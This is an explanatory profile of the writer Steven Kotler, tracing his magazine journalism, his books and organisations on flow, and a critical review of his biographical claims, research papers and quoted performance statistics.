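# Steven Kotler: from magazine journalist to flow researcher and co-author with Peter Diamandis

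## Who is Steven Kotler, and what did he do as a journalist?

Steven Kotler (born 1967) is an American writer and the founder and executive director of the Flow Research Collective, an organisation that studies and teaches flow. He is best known for his books on flow and human performance, including *The Rise of Superman* (2014) and *The Art of Impossible* (2021), and for technology forecasting, mostly in four books with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, from *Abundance* (2012) to *We Are As Gods* (2026). He came to both subjects from magazine journalism, where he wrote about science and scientists.

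Flow is a state of complete absorption in a task, in which people report losing self-consciousness and track of time. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi named it and first studied it. In an interview for Fresh Consulting's podcast *The Future of Human Performance*, Kotler defined it as a state in which "we feel our best and we perform our best", but admitted that this definition isn't very useful. Because it includes high performance, it also makes the claim that flow improves performance nearly true by definition. *How 'Flow' Unlocks Heights of Human Performance*, from the public broadcaster KQED, avoids this problem by describing flow as complete focus, peace of mind and instinctive action.

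Exponential technology is Diamandis and Kotler's term for a technology that repeatedly doubles in performance while its price falls. They base the idea on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ten doublings multiply performance about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold, so forecasts based on the idea rise steeply.

### Training and early work

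Kotler's degrees are in writing, though he now describes himself as a scientist as well as a journalist. He studied English and creative writing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, finishing in 1989, and took a master's in creative writing at Johns Hopkins University. The date of the master's is uncertain. One published date, 1993, is unsourced. Speaking off the cuff, Kotler told Fresh Consulting that he was out of college in 1989 and out of graduate school in 1991. Without a university record, there is no good way to choose between the two dates for the master's.

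Kotler says that when he started out, his one rule for choosing work was that it had to let him have extraordinary adventures and get paid to write about them. He says he turned down stable jobs because of this rule and for years could not cover his rent. He also traces his approach to performing as a magician during his boyhood in Cleveland, starting with birthday parties at eleven. He says magic taught him that every feat that looks impossible has an underlying process that other people can learn. He makes the same assumption in his later books.

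There are few details about Kotler's first jobs. According to *About Steven*, the biography on his website, he covered music early in his career and helped launch five national magazines, which he does not name. His first novel, *The Angle Quickest for Flight*, came out in 1999. The author's note under Salon's *Building a better mosquito* (2004) still introduced him as a novelist first and a magazine writer second.

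### How much he published, and where

Biographies of Kotler differ on how many publications his work has appeared in. Lifeboat Foundation's *Steven Kotler, M.A* gives more than 50, and the notes to *Steven Kotler on Abundance*, a podcast interview by Danaylov (2012), give over 60. The Fresh Consulting introduction gives over 100, and Kotler's own site gives over 120, including scientific journals. The number may have grown over time, but none of the four sources lists the publications.

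*Tomorrowland*, Kotler's 2015 collection of his journalism, lists the outlet and month for sixteen pieces, which ran in ten outlets. *Playboy* and *LA Weekly* published three each, *Discover* and *Wired* two each, and the *New York Times Magazine*, *The Atlantic*, *Salon*, *Slate*, *Make* and the website EcoHearth one each. The evidence that he wrote for *GQ*, *Outside*, *Popular Science*, *Men's Journal*, *Details*, *Variety* and *Maxim* is weaker, because it comes from biographical notes of the kind writers usually supply themselves.

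The biographies also list *Forbes* beside the *New York Times Magazine* without distinguishing between two kinds of publishing. An editor normally commissions a national magazine feature, and a fact-checker often reviews it. Contributors to the *Forbes* website and bloggers for *Psychology Today* work with far less editing or fact-checking. Kotler did both kinds of work. His *Psychology Today* blog, The Playing Field, covered the science of sport and culture, and one of his *Forbes* posts, from April 2015, carried the full title of his book *Tomorrowland* a month before it went on sale.

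### Three features

The earliest piece in the collection is "Everlasting: The Genius Who Sticks Around Forever", from the *New York Times Magazine* of June 2000. The magazine devoted its 11 June issue to short articles on the technology of 2010, and Kotler's was almost certainly one of them. One item in the issue was about chips that would record the brain's chemical activity over a lifetime so that someone could replay it later, which fits his title well.

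The mosquito article, which *Salon* ran on 7 January 2004, is a fuller example of what he could do. It reports that mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides and the malaria parasite to drugs, so seven teams in America and Europe were trying to build a mosquito that could not carry the disease. Kotler explains the method step by step. Researchers attach a useful gene to a "jumping gene", a short piece of DNA that can insert itself into a chromosome. They add a jellyfish gene that makes the insect's eyes glow green, so they can see whether the change has worked without killing and dissecting the insect. In geneticist Marcelo Jacobs-Lorena's version, the new gene blocks the receptors in the mosquito's gut to which the parasite attaches, and the parasite dies before it can reproduce. Anthony James, at the University of California, Irvine, was targeting the salivary glands, where the parasite's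 journey through the mosquito ends, and had cut malaria levels in the insect by 99 percent.

Kotler also describes the obstacles. The successes were with animal forms of malaria, and the gene that worked against the rodent parasite did not work against the human one. Modified mosquitoes would also have to leave more offspring than wild ones to displace them. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences report had rated the chance that modified insects would escape and breed with wild ones as high. Kotler argues that the modified mosquito was feasible and badly needed, but that nobody could rule out serious ecological damage.

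That is a fair account of a hard question, though almost every doubt in it comes from scientists who wanted the work to go ahead. Salon also published the claim that nowhere else were scientists altering genes to stop the spread of disease, which is surely too broad and has no support in the article. More than eleven years later, after *Tomorrowland* appeared, Kotler returned to the material in *Newsweek*. He repeated, with one word added, the entomologist Peter Atkinson's warning about what might happen over ten thousand generations of mosquitoes, and this time told readers that they were about to find out.

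In July 2005, Kotler wrote about out-of-body and near-death experiences in *Extreme States*, a feature for *Discover*. He begins with his first skydive, in 1984, when he seemed to watch his own body fall from about twenty feet away. He then reports that Melvin Morse, a paediatrician who set out to debunk near-death reports, collected them from 23 of 26 children whom doctors had revived. James Whinnery, a specialist in aerospace medicine, spent sixteen years spinning fighter pilots in a Navy centrifuge and noticed that the longer they blacked out, the more their experiences resembled near-death ones. Brain scans of meditating Buddhists and praying Franciscan nuns showed less activity in the parietal lobes, which help people sense where their body ends. Kotler concludes that the brain produces these states by ordinary physical means under extreme conditions, though no one can explain a few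 of the memories.

Kotler's explanations are clear, but his use of statistics is shakier. He writes that Morse interviewed 160 revived children, then reports a result for 26 without explaining the difference. He says that other scientists duplicated Morse's findings, most recently the Dutch cardiologist Pim van Lommel. But by the article's own numbers, 88 percent of Morse's revived children had a near-death experience, compared with 18 percent of van Lommel's patients (62 of 344), and Kotler doesn't address this very large gap. Later, the psychologist Willoughby Britton says that an unusual brain-wave pattern in 22 percent of her near-death group is beyond the realm of chance, but that was only five of 23 people.

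Kotler stayed interested in the subject. His website says he once flew in a Russian MiG-17 until the g-forces knocked him out, to test a theory about near-death experiences. His description today of the most intense flow, in which the self fades until a person feels "one with everything", is close to what he wrote about the meditators and nuns in 2005.

### *Tomorrowland* and its method

*Tomorrowland* collects these features and about a dozen others on the theme of science fiction becoming fact. Its subjects include a bionic soldier, life extension, psychedelic research and bioweapons. Kotler updated and expanded the articles for the book, so the chapters are not an exact record of what he wrote at the time.

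In these pieces, Kotler looks for a field in which something long imagined has just become possible, finds a person who has spent years on it, and explains the science through that person's career. Whinnery and his centrifuge are typical, and so is Morse, who planned a debunking study and ended up writing three popular books on near-death experiences. The mosquito piece instead follows a series of scientists, each picking up where the last one got stuck. This approach makes molecular biology readable, but it also means that the main source on a technology is often the person with the most at stake in it. How far a reader can trust a piece therefore depends on how hard Kotler looked for someone who disagreed.

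### Artificial sight, then and now

Kotler's "Vision Quest", in the September 2002 issue of *Wired*, was about William Dobelle, who had been trying since the late 1970s to give blind people a kind of vision by stimulating the brain directly. Electrical stimulation of a blind person's brain can produce phosphenes, small spots of white light, as The New Atlantis' *Was Blind, But Now I See* explains. In Dobelle's system, a tiny camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a portable computer that the patient wore. The signal then passed through a metal jack in the skull to electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex. In *Cortical Cybernetic Implants* (2002), an item about the story on the technology news site Slashdot, the poster and editor were impressed by the jack, the rate of one frame per second and the $100,000 price. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Virtual light* (2002) especially liked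 Kotler's comparison with a rival design by a researcher named Normann, whose electrodes go into the cortex instead of resting on top of it.

Artificial sight is also Kotler's favourite example from *We Are As Gods*, his most recent book with Diamandis. This time the device is a retinal implant from Max Hodak's company, Science Corporation. Kotler told Fresh Consulting that it "cures macular degeneration", which he said affects 170 to 180 million people and is the world's largest cause of blindness. He described the result as a miracle of biblical proportion.

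The New Atlantis points out that artificial retinas help only people who still have some functioning retinal cells, which is why researchers such as Dobelle tried to bypass the eye altogether. The two stories are therefore a poor example of exponential growth, because the newer implant is a different technology for a different group of patients.

Kotler's claims have also become looser. A retinal implant replaces the function of lost light-sensing cells but doesn't treat the disease, so "cures" is too strong. Cataract causes more blindness worldwide than macular degeneration does, and most people with macular degeneration are not blind. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because an interview about a new book is more relaxed than a *Wired* feature. Still, the 2002 story included a price, a frame rate and a competitor, all of which are missing from the 2026 example as he tells it.

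### The money

Kotler says that his trade collapsed twice, first in the dot-com crash of 2001. By his account, he was earning three dollars a word for 10,000-word articles on a Friday and was out of work by Monday, and the jobs that followed paid 25 cents a word for 2,000 words. On those figures, his fee for an article fell from $30,000 to $500. He moved towards books, and then, he says, "books went away in 2008".

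Kotler is the only source for the rates, and he cited them to Fresh Consulting to argue that programmers worried about artificial intelligence were facing something writers had already lived through. His own career also seems to have suffered less than the story suggests. Both of his *Wired* features in *Tomorrowland* date from 2002, after the first crash, and *Abundance* came out four years after the second. The collection has eight pieces from 2000 to September 2007, eight from March 2010 onwards and none in between. The gap could reflect a bad stretch for him as a magazine writer, but *Tomorrowland* is only a selection, and he was presumably spending part of that time on *A Small Furry Prayer*, his 2010 book about dog rescue.

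## How did he turn from reporting on flow to building organisations around it?

Kotler's interest in altered states began in his reporting and became personal through an illness. According to the public radio programme To the Best of Our Knowledge, he caught Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection, and spent three years on the couch until a friend took him surfing and he began to recover. Good Times reported that the illness left him so confused that he kept lists to remind himself of things like what the dog was. He told Publishers Weekly (2006) that he was so ill he was suicidal when he agreed to go surfing, and that "surfing gave me life".

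Kotler describes what he did next in *West of Jesus* (2006). On a surfing trip to Mexico, he heard a story about the Conductor, a magical figure who controls the waves. He had heard the same story eight years earlier in Indonesia. According to Publishers Weekly, he then went looking for its source and for the roots of surfers' mysticism. In a passage reprinted by the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, Kotler recalls surfing far better than usual, with panoramic vision and an altered sense of time. The next time he went out, these effects were gone, and he writes that "suddenly normal wasn't good enough".

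He looked for an explanation in the brain scans he had covered for *Discover* in 2005. According to Varnam's *Book Review*, the book links out-of-body experiences in sport to the same quieting of the parietal lobes, along with more activity in parts of the right temporal lobe. Kotler has built on this comparison between sport and mysticism ever since. His own recovery is weaker evidence for it, because people often improve after a long illness, and surfing also gave him exercise, company and a reason to leave the house.

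His next book, *A Small Furry Prayer* (2010), drew on the dog sanctuary he had co-founded in New Mexico. He returned to writing about sport in 2014.

### *The Rise of Superman*

In *The Rise of Superman* (2014), Kotler tries to explain why action sports advanced so fast. Within a generation, surfers were riding far bigger waves, and skateboarders and snowboarders were landing tricks that had once looked impossible. He argues that these athletes had learned to reach flow. Action sports are full of what he calls flow triggers, conditions such as uninterrupted concentration that make flow more likely. A surfer on a huge wave has to concentrate, because a lapse could be fatal.

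Kotler then extended the argument to everyone else, telling SAP that flow lies between boredom and anxiety and is "an entirely trainable skill". Thermo Fisher Scientific later passed his advice on to laboratory researchers, along with a four-stage cycle of struggle, release, flow and recovery.

Even if elite athletes are often in flow, flow may not be the reason their sports advanced, because the equipment changed too. Jet skis began towing surfers into waves too fast to catch by paddling. Giant ramps threw skateboarders higher and gave them more time to spin. Tom Schaar, whom SAP's interviewer mentions, won an X Games skateboarding gold medal at twelve and made his name on such ramps. Kotler's examples are also mostly stars, such as the surfer Laird Hamilton and the skateboarder Danny Way. The comparison leaves out athletes who reached flow just as often but got hurt or never became famous.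 A better test would follow athletes with similar ability and equipment, and see whether those in flow more often improved faster.

### The Flow Genome Project

By the time the book came out, Kotler had a professional stake in its conclusion. He and Jamie Wheal, a former wilderness guide, were running the Flow Genome Project, an organisation in Austin, Texas, that promoted and taught flow.

Biographies disagree about who founded the Project. Big Think's *Jamie Wheal* calls Wheal the founder and says he founded it in 2011. The Brainfluence Podcast introduced Kotler as co-founder and director of research, and The Conference Board's *Steven Kotler* lists him as co-founder and director. The best evidence for a joint founding is that Wheal told 24Life he launched the Project with Kotler, since he had little reason to share the credit unless it was true. The 2011 date has no comparable support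 from Kotler's side.

The Project described itself as a research organisation, but its public activity was mostly training. On The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #287*, Kotler said it had mainly served top athletes and the military until *The Rise of Superman* brought in bankers, stockbrokers and Fortune 100 companies. 24 Hour Fitness' *Bracing For Impact* describes a workshop at Esalen, a retreat centre in California, whose participants included doctors, athletes and Facebook executives. The Project also sold courses to the public, and one former customer said the introductory course cost about $500. Its head of growth, Rian Doris, generated over $1 million in sales, according to The Org's *Rian Doris*.

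### *Stealing Fire*

Kotler says his next book on the subject grew out of the Project's talks. After he and Wheal spoke about flow, audience members would ask about other ways of changing their state of mind. Some Wall Street traders were stimulating their brains with electrodes before work. Navy SEALs were going on two-week silent retreats, and teams of Silicon Valley engineers were taking very small doses of psychedelics.

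In *Stealing Fire* (2017), Kotler and Wheal put flow, meditation and psychedelic states into one category, which they call ecstasis, from the Greek for stepping outside oneself. They say that in all these states people lose their sense of self, lose track of time, feel that action is effortless and take in more information. They argue that advances in psychology, neurobiology, pharmacology and technology are making such states easier to reach. The broader category greatly widened what the Project could teach but made the theory harder to test, because a silent retreat and a dose of LSD may feel alike in some ways without working alike in the brain or improving the same skills.

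On the podcast, Kotler described the book's subject as a $4 trillion underground revolution in people altering their consciousness to perform better. That would have been about a fifth of the American economy in 2017, so the total must include much ordinary spending by people who were not trying to improve their performance.

Kirkus Reviews called *Stealing Fire* "a jargon-heavy, superficial primer on altered states", but found it useful as a sampler. The reviewer complained that the authors drew their case studies from their day jobs and that the result was a patchwork. According to the publisher's much more favourable description, reproduced by IIM Bangalore Library, CNBC and *Strategy + Business* named the book one of the best business books of 2017.

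The retired neurobiologist Deric Bownds was harsher than Kirkus. In *Modern flimflam men*, Bownds (2017) wrote that the notes looked respectable but led to a jumble of review articles, and that two links to supporting material did not work. He suspected that any benefit from the Project's methods was a placebo effect. A commenter named Lucas, evidently on the Project's staff, replied that the broken links were a mistake and supplied new ones. Another commenter complained that the new links only promoted the book.

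Wheal also replied, pointing to more than 15,000 words of endnotes and listing the universities where he had spoken or was working with researchers. He added that only five of the book's 300 pages dealt with the Project. But Bownds had objected to what the notes contained, and neither their length nor a list of universities answers that objection.

Several former customers joined the discussion. Mike Walterman, who took two courses, said that in the first he learned a lot from his classmates and very little from the staff. Another customer found plenty of good material but thought it incoherent and expensive. People with complaints are more likely to comment on a post like this one, so the thread is a poor guide to how most customers felt. The complaints also concern Wheal's teaching more than Kotler's.

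### The Flow Research Collective

Kotler left the Project in early 2019 and started the Flow Research Collective. The best evidence for the date is a copy of Doris's LinkedIn profile at Icebreaker Labs, which shows Doris leaving the Project and co-founding the Collective in March 2019. That August, a member of the Collective's staff emailed Bownds to ask him to replace the Project's name and link on his blog with the Collective's. Bownds (2019) published the email in *A Schism in Flow-land*. In it, the staff member called the Collective "Steven's new company" and wrote that Kotler had resigned from the old one, but gave no reason for the split. The Flow Genome Project still exists, and Wheal sells one-to-one advisory sessions through it.

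Requests like this probably explain why some pages seem to place Kotler at the Collective before it existed. The written introduction to the Art of Manliness episode now names the Collective, but the host names the Project in the transcript. The notes to Danaylov's 2012 interview also mention the Collective because someone revised them in 2024.

Kotler's website calls him the founder of the Flow Research Collective. The Collective's *Flow Radio* page does too, but it also calls Doris a co-founder, and another of its pages for the podcast adds Conor Murphy. It therefore seems fairest to call Kotler the lead founder and the other two co-founders. Doris was chief operating officer in November 2019, according to the Optimal Performance Podcast (2019), and his profile lists him as chief executive until December 2024.

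The Collective's best-known course was Zero to Dangerous, for entrepreneurs, executives and other office workers. It was on sale by November 2019, when the notes to Doris's podcast interview included a link for booking a free coaching call. The podcast's host, Sean McCormick, supplied a testimonial for *Invest In Future Flow Today*, a sales page on Kotler's website for an eight-week course that Kotler taught live on Zoom. The site now offers workshops, a three-day "Velocity Weekend" for executives and founders, and a year-long group called the Alliance.

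The Collective has trained 35,000 people in 156 countries, according to the website. Doris's profile mentions more than 15,000 founders and executives, who could be a subset of the 35,000. Kotler also says he has helped over a million people use flow, a figure that presumably includes readers and podcast listeners. The clients he and Doris name include Audi, Accenture, Meta, the US Air Force and the Navy SEALs. These lists don't show whether a client bought months of training or a single talk.

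Doris says revenue reached $15 million in two years without outside investment, and passed $50 million in total within about five. The Org gives a "run rate" of $20 million after roughly two years. Both could be right, because a run rate projects a recent month or quarter over a whole year. But all these figures appear in Doris's own biographies or profiles of him, and there are no published accounts to check them against.

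### Company or nonprofit?

The Collective began as a company, and its staff called it one in 2019. Its podcast page also calls it a company, but Kotler's site says that "today" it is a nonprofit research organisation working on post-traumatic stress and depression in veterans and first responders, and on the neurological disease ALS. A nonprofit can charge for courses and pay salaries, but it can't distribute profits to owners.

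It is unclear from the site when this changed, or whether the original company converted, closed or still operates beside the nonprofit. The change may have come when Doris left in December 2024, but that is only a guess. By April 2026 he was running another training business, FlowState. According to Audible, FlowState's clients include Accenture, Audi, Facebook, Bain and the US Air Force, all of which Doris had also listed as clients of the Collective. It is also unclear whether the fees for the courses on Kotler's site go to the nonprofit. Tax filings or registration records could answer most of these questions.

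On his website, Steven Kotler says that *Forbes* named the Collective one of America's fastest-growing companies in 2021. He doesn't name the list, and the claim has no independent support. The best-known ranking of this kind is the Inc. 5000, which *Inc.* magazine publishes. According to ThinkAdvisor (2025), the 2025 edition required companies to have had revenue by March 2021. If the same four-year rule applied to the 2021 edition, a company needed revenue by March 2017, two years before the Collective existed, so confusing *Forbes* with *Inc.* wouldn't explain the claim. Doris's profile says that he made the *Forbes* 30 Under 30, but that is a list of people, not companies.

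### Later books and the university fellowship

Kotler turned his training advice into a general handbook in *The Art of Impossible* (2021), which covers motivation, learning, creativity and flow. The book seems to have brought people into the Collective. One commenter on Bownds's blog wrote of having "bought my way into the collective" by pre-ordering it.

For *Gnar Country* (2023), Kotler made himself the subject again. At 53 he taught himself park skiing, which means doing tricks on jumps and rails, to test his ideas about performance in later life. He then tried his methods on eighteen adults aged 29 to 68. The group was a better test than Kotler alone, who was already an experienced skier, but eighteen willing volunteers can't show how well the methods would work for most people. Without a similar group that took ordinary lessons, it would also be hard to tell how much his methods added.

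Kotler is now a Distinguished Research Fellow at Florida Atlantic University's Center for Complex Systems and Brain Sciences, according to his website. He gives no starting date and doesn't say whether the post is paid. Michael Mannino, the Collective's chief science officer, holds the same title, according to home.social. The fellowship gives Kotler a university affiliation for his research, but it isn't a doctorate or a professorship, and the title alone is little evidence of the quality of the work.

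### The credentials in his biographies

Kotler's website lists three Pulitzer Prize nominations for his work. An earlier biography, Big Think's *Steven Kotler*, lists two. The Org's *Steven Kotler* identifies the two nominated books as *A Small Furry Prayer* and *Stealing Fire*, and Kotler has since announced a nomination for *Gnar Country*.

The Pulitzer office uses "nominee" only for finalists, whom its juries select, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* discourages people from claiming a nomination just because someone submitted their work. The publishing editor Sivasubramaniam explains in *How You (or Anyone) Can Be a Pulitzer Prize Nominee* that submitting a book took only an online form, a copy of the work and $50. None of Kotler's three books was a finalist, so "three Pulitzer Prize nominations" is misleading by the prize's own definition. The books may well have been entered, but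 the Pulitzer office doesn't disclose entries.

The praise from the *New York Times* is harder to check. Kotler's biography page quotes the newspaper as calling him "one of the world's leading experts in ultimate human performance", while his home page has "one of the world's leading experts on human performance", also in quotation marks. Neither page names an article, writer or date. The *Times* covered the Project in 2017, in Casey Schwartz's "How to Hack Your Brain (for $5,000)", but the passages Bownds quotes from it contain neither version.

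"Ultimate human performance" is also Kotler's own phrase, from the subtitle of *The Rise of Superman*, and the Project used it to describe its work. Big Think and The Org print nearly the same praise without attributing it to the *Times*. The *Times* may have published one of the two versions, but without the original article there is no good reason to treat either as the newspaper's independent judgement.

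On one page, Kotler calls himself a serial entrepreneur who has founded or helped launch more than seventeen companies, but further down he puts the number at over sixteen. His list includes five magazines, two dog charities, a short-lived forest-fire nonprofit and a defunct sportswriting programme for inner-city children. He has clearly started or joined many ventures, but several were not companies in the usual sense.

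## What is his flow research, and how well do his figures hold up?

In books, talks and courses, Kotler teaches a model of how people get into flow and quotes large figures for flow's effect on productivity, learning and creativity. Since 2022, he has also co-written papers for peer-reviewed journals. These are mostly theory, and their claims are much more cautious than those in his interviews.

### The model

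Kotler told Fresh Consulting that peak performance means "getting our biology to work for us rather than against us". He thinks training based on psychology often fails because psychology differs so much from person to person, while the underlying brain mechanisms are the same in everyone. This is too simple. Two people can share a mechanism and still respond very differently to the same task, because what absorbs them depends on their skills and interests.

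In the model, flow follows focus. A person takes on a task hard enough to demand full attention, and at first it feels like a struggle. The struggle raises norepinephrine, a brain chemical that Kotler associates with both curiosity and anxiety. A little helps people concentrate and learn, but too much makes their thinking cautious and rigid. A person who stays focused on the task can enter flow. Kotler calls the most intense version "macro flow" and the mild version "micro flow", as when someone sits down to write a quick email and finds that an hour has gone.

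The first flow trigger on Kotler's list is complete concentration. Other well-known conditions are clear goals, immediate feedback and a balance between a task's difficulty and the person's skill. These come from Csikszentmihalyi's research. Kotler's main contribution has been to turn such conditions into a routine people can practise.

Before he trains anyone, Kotler asks whether they can pay their bills with a little left over and whether they believe they have some control over their lives. He says people who are worried about food or rent are too afraid to train, and people who feel powerless can't summon the energy. This screening may be sensible, but it makes his clients' later success weaker evidence for the training, because he has chosen people who were already likely to do well.

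Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a moderate amount of stress works best. *High Performance Cognition*, a 2020 editorial introducing a set of studies, describes an experiment by Chin and Kales. They used breathing and muscle exercises to vary people's physical arousal, then gave them the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word. Both flow and performance were highest at moderate arousal. That fits Kotler's model, but it also illustrates how flow and performance can rise together without one causing the other.

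### The 90-minute block

Kotler's main practical advice is to start the day with about 90 minutes of uninterrupted work on the hardest task. He tells people to turn off their phones, email and notifications, and to have any necessary conversations beforehand. He calls this probably the most important thing anyone can do for their performance, and says most people don't do it because it seems too small.

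The advice is good whether or not the theory is right. Kotler says that the average executive gets distracted about four times every 15 minutes, which would be 24 times in one of these 90-minute blocks. Removing most of those interruptions should help even if the executive never enters flow, so the routine working for someone doesn't show that flow was responsible.

His reason for choosing 90 minutes is weaker. He says the brain has a built-in period of focus lasting 90 to 110 minutes, the waking counterpart of the sleep cycle. Sleep cycles of roughly that length are well established, but there is much less evidence for a matching cycle of attention during the day. People also differ in when they are most alert, so some would do better with the block later in the day.

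### The papers

Kotler's first major paper on flow, *First few seconds for flow*, came out in *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews* in 2022. He wrote it with Mannino, his colleague at the Collective; Scott Kelso, who studies how parts of the brain coordinate; and Richard Huskey, who has studied flow with brain imaging. The paper reviews research on large brain networks and three chemical systems, including dopamine, and proposes a theory of the sequence of events when flow begins, but it reports no new experiment. Kotler and his co-authors say that research "has begun to uncover" some of what happens in the brain, and they hope their framework will lead to testable hypotheses.

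Three later papers apply related ideas to intuition and meaning. *Flow and intuition* (Kotler, Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why people in flow seem to have intuition and control at once, although psychologists usually describe intuition as fast and unconscious and control as slow and deliberate. It uses active inference, a theory developed by co-author Karl Friston, which treats the brain as constantly predicting what it will sense and acting to reduce its uncertainty. On this account, years of practice give an expert mental habits that a cue can set off. For example, a climber who sees a familiar kind of hold becomes very confident about the next move and makes it without weighing up alternatives, planning very precisely but only a short way ahead.

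The paper also calls anecdotal Kotler's reports from 2006 and 2014 that intuition becomes clearer and more accurate in flow, and says that nobody had formally tested the idea. Kotler published *West of Jesus* in 2006 and *The Rise of Superman* in 2014. People in flow might only feel more certain of their hunches, so a test would have to compare the hunches with what happened.

*Pathfinding* (2025) reviews research on intuition and proposes a theory of what it is for. Kotler and Mannino wrote it with colleagues including Friston, Kelso and György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University. They suggest that intuition began as a way of deciding where to move next, and that it gives a simple signal to go or not. They think this signal may involve sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus during which the brain replays past experiences and tries out possible future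 ones.

They do review some data, including a 2006 study in which people judged whether pixelated drawings showed a real object. When people sensed that a drawing did, there was more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps with emotional decisions. This is reasonable evidence that a hunch has a measurable counterpart in the brain, but it doesn't test the proposal about ripples.

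The newest and most ambitious paper, *Strange attractors* (Kotler, Mannino and colleagues, 2026), argues that flow, synchronicity and a sense of purpose are one brain process working over different lengths of time. Synchronicity is the feeling that a coincidence is meaningful, as when someone thinks of an old friend and the phone rings. It lasts seconds to minutes, flow lasts minutes to hours, and purpose lasts months or years. The paper, again co-authored by Friston and Kelso, predicts links between each experience and signals such as ripples and a brain wave called the P300b.

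Some of the theory needs to be stated more precisely before anyone could test it. In one paragraph, the authors say both that prediction errors "vanish" in flow and that they "are not eliminated but absorbed". Finding such errors during flow would count against the first statement but support the second. The authors also argue that synchronicity differs from merely seeing patterns that aren't there because it reduces uncertainty and makes a person's beliefs fit together better. But false beliefs can do that too, and conspiracy theories are popular partly because they make confusing events seem to fit.

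Kotler's co-authors Friston and Buzsáki are a point in his favour, because they are very prominent neuroscientists with little reason to put their names to work they thought was worthless. But all four papers are theory or review, so none has a sample or result of its own. OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, also lists a paper in *Psychophysiology*, a journal that mostly publishes experiments, so these four may not be his whole output.

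The two papers from 2025 list only the Flow Research Collective as Kotler's affiliation, and the one from October 2026 adds Florida Atlantic University, where Kelso works. Kotler's university fellowship therefore probably began in 2025 or 2026.

On his website, Steven Kotler lists *Nature* among the journals that have published him. He may mean *Pathfinding*, which appeared in *Communications Biology*, a less selective journal from the same publisher. He also describes himself as co-author of a Springer textbook, *Performance Neuroscience*. The site dates it to 2026 but still lists it as a current project, so it is unclear whether it has been published.

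### The 500, 230 and 700 percent figures

In the Fresh Consulting interview, Kotler gave three figures for the effects of flow without naming a study for any of them. He said McKinsey had found that top executives were 500 percent more productive, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had found that soldiers learned 230 percent faster. He also said his own lab and others had found that people were 400 to 700 percent more creative.

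The McKinsey figure probably comes from a 2013 article in *McKinsey Quarterly*, the consultancy's own magazine. McKinsey's consultants had asked executives how much more productive they were at their peak than on average, and the most common answer from senior executives was five times. These were the executives' own estimates, not measurements of their output, and people tend to remember their best days fondly. Executives would also give a large number with or without flow, because the question compares their best performance with their average.

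Kotler's version also raises the figure, because five times as productive means 400 percent more, not 500 percent more. That error is minor compared with the word "found", which presents an opinion as a measurement.

The origin of the DARPA figure is unclear. Taken literally, it means that soldiers in flow learned 3.3 times as fast as normal, so a ten-hour course would take about three hours. To judge this, we would need to know how many soldiers took part, what they were learning and how anyone knew they were in flow. If the researchers also gave them other help, such as feedback on their brain activity or electrical stimulation, that might explain the improvement.

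The creativity figure is also untraced, and creativity has no natural unit. Suppose someone can usually think of ten uses for a brick, and in flow thinks of fifty. That is an increase of 400 percent, but the extra forty might all be dull. If judges rated the ideas from one to ten instead, someone who normally scored three couldn't improve by 400 percent. Without knowing what the labs measured, it is hard to say what the claim means or whether it is true.

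More generally, *Hyperfocus*, a 2019 psychology review, pointed out that Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues had consistently described flow as a high-performance state despite limited evidence that it improves performance. The review discussed experiments in which Keller and colleagues gave people quiz questions that were always too easy, always too hard or adjusted to how well each person was doing. The adjusted questions were supposed to produce flow. This is a sensible way to study the experience of flow, but scores are a poor measure of its benefits, since people will get the most right when the questions are easy.

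Good performance may also cause flow. The 2020 editorial describes a study in which Cowley and colleagues had people learn a steering task over eight sessions, with 40 trials in total. The flow people reported was strongly related to how well they could expect to do on each trial, which the researchers estimated from each person's learning curve, but it did not increase over the sessions. If people feel flow partly because things are going well, comparing their work in and out of flow will exaggerate the effect of flow.

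*A Scoping Review of Flow Research*, which covers 252 studies published between 2000 and 2016, calls for more experiments and long-term studies to work out what causes what. It is still quite plausible that flow helps people work or learn better, especially if it keeps them at a task for longer. But nothing here supports an effect as large as the figures Kotler quotes, and he should stop presenting those figures as findings unless he can name the studies behind them.

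### Two experiments retold

Kotler often explains his ideas by describing experiments, and one of his favourites is Csikszentmihalyi's study of what happens when people go without flow. Kotler told Fresh Consulting that Csikszentmihalyi spent three days in the 1960s interrupting people whenever they began to focus. By the end, according to Kotler, they seemed extremely burned out and said that they were hostile or that life had no meaning. He compares this with the modern office, where messages interrupt people all day.

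Csikszentmihalyi's own account, in *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975), is quite different. He asked people to carry on with everything they had to do but, for two days, to give up the small things they did for their own sake, such as daydreaming, doodling or chatting. Nobody interrupted them. They were more tired and irritable afterwards, so Kotler is right that the effects were surprisingly strong for such a short experiment.

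But the study doesn't support his comparison with the office. Many managers would call daydreaming and chatting distractions, and people felt worse when they gave them up. If anything, the experiment is evidence against filling the whole day with serious work. The study was also small, and the participants knew they were giving up things they enjoyed, which may have led them to expect to feel bad.

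Kotler's account of a team-flow experiment is closer to the original. He says that in 2022 Mohammad Shehata, a colleague at Caltech, found that group flow has its own signal in the brain. Shehata and his co-authors actually published the study in 2021. They recorded the brain activity of pairs of people playing a music video game together. In some rounds they disrupted the teamwork with a barrier that kept the players from seeing each other, and in others they disrupted the flow by scrambling the music. When both were intact, the researchers saw more of certain fast brain waves in the middle temporal cortex, a region at the side of the brain, and more synchrony between the two players' brains.

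This is a clever design, because it separates flow from simply being in a team. Kotler's use of it is less convincing. He says group flow has now been "mapped and measured", and treats this as a step towards cooperation on problems like climate change. A signal from pairs playing one game may not appear in a business meeting, and we can learn very little from it about how countries could agree on carbon emissions.

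He also recommends Syneurgy, which his chief science officer helped to build. He says it analyses recordings of video meetings and reports on trust, synchrony between brains and how prone the team is to group flow. But video doesn't measure brain activity directly, so the software can only infer it from things like speech and pupil size, and the team-flow study doesn't show that such inferences are accurate.

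### Is flow "completely measurable"?

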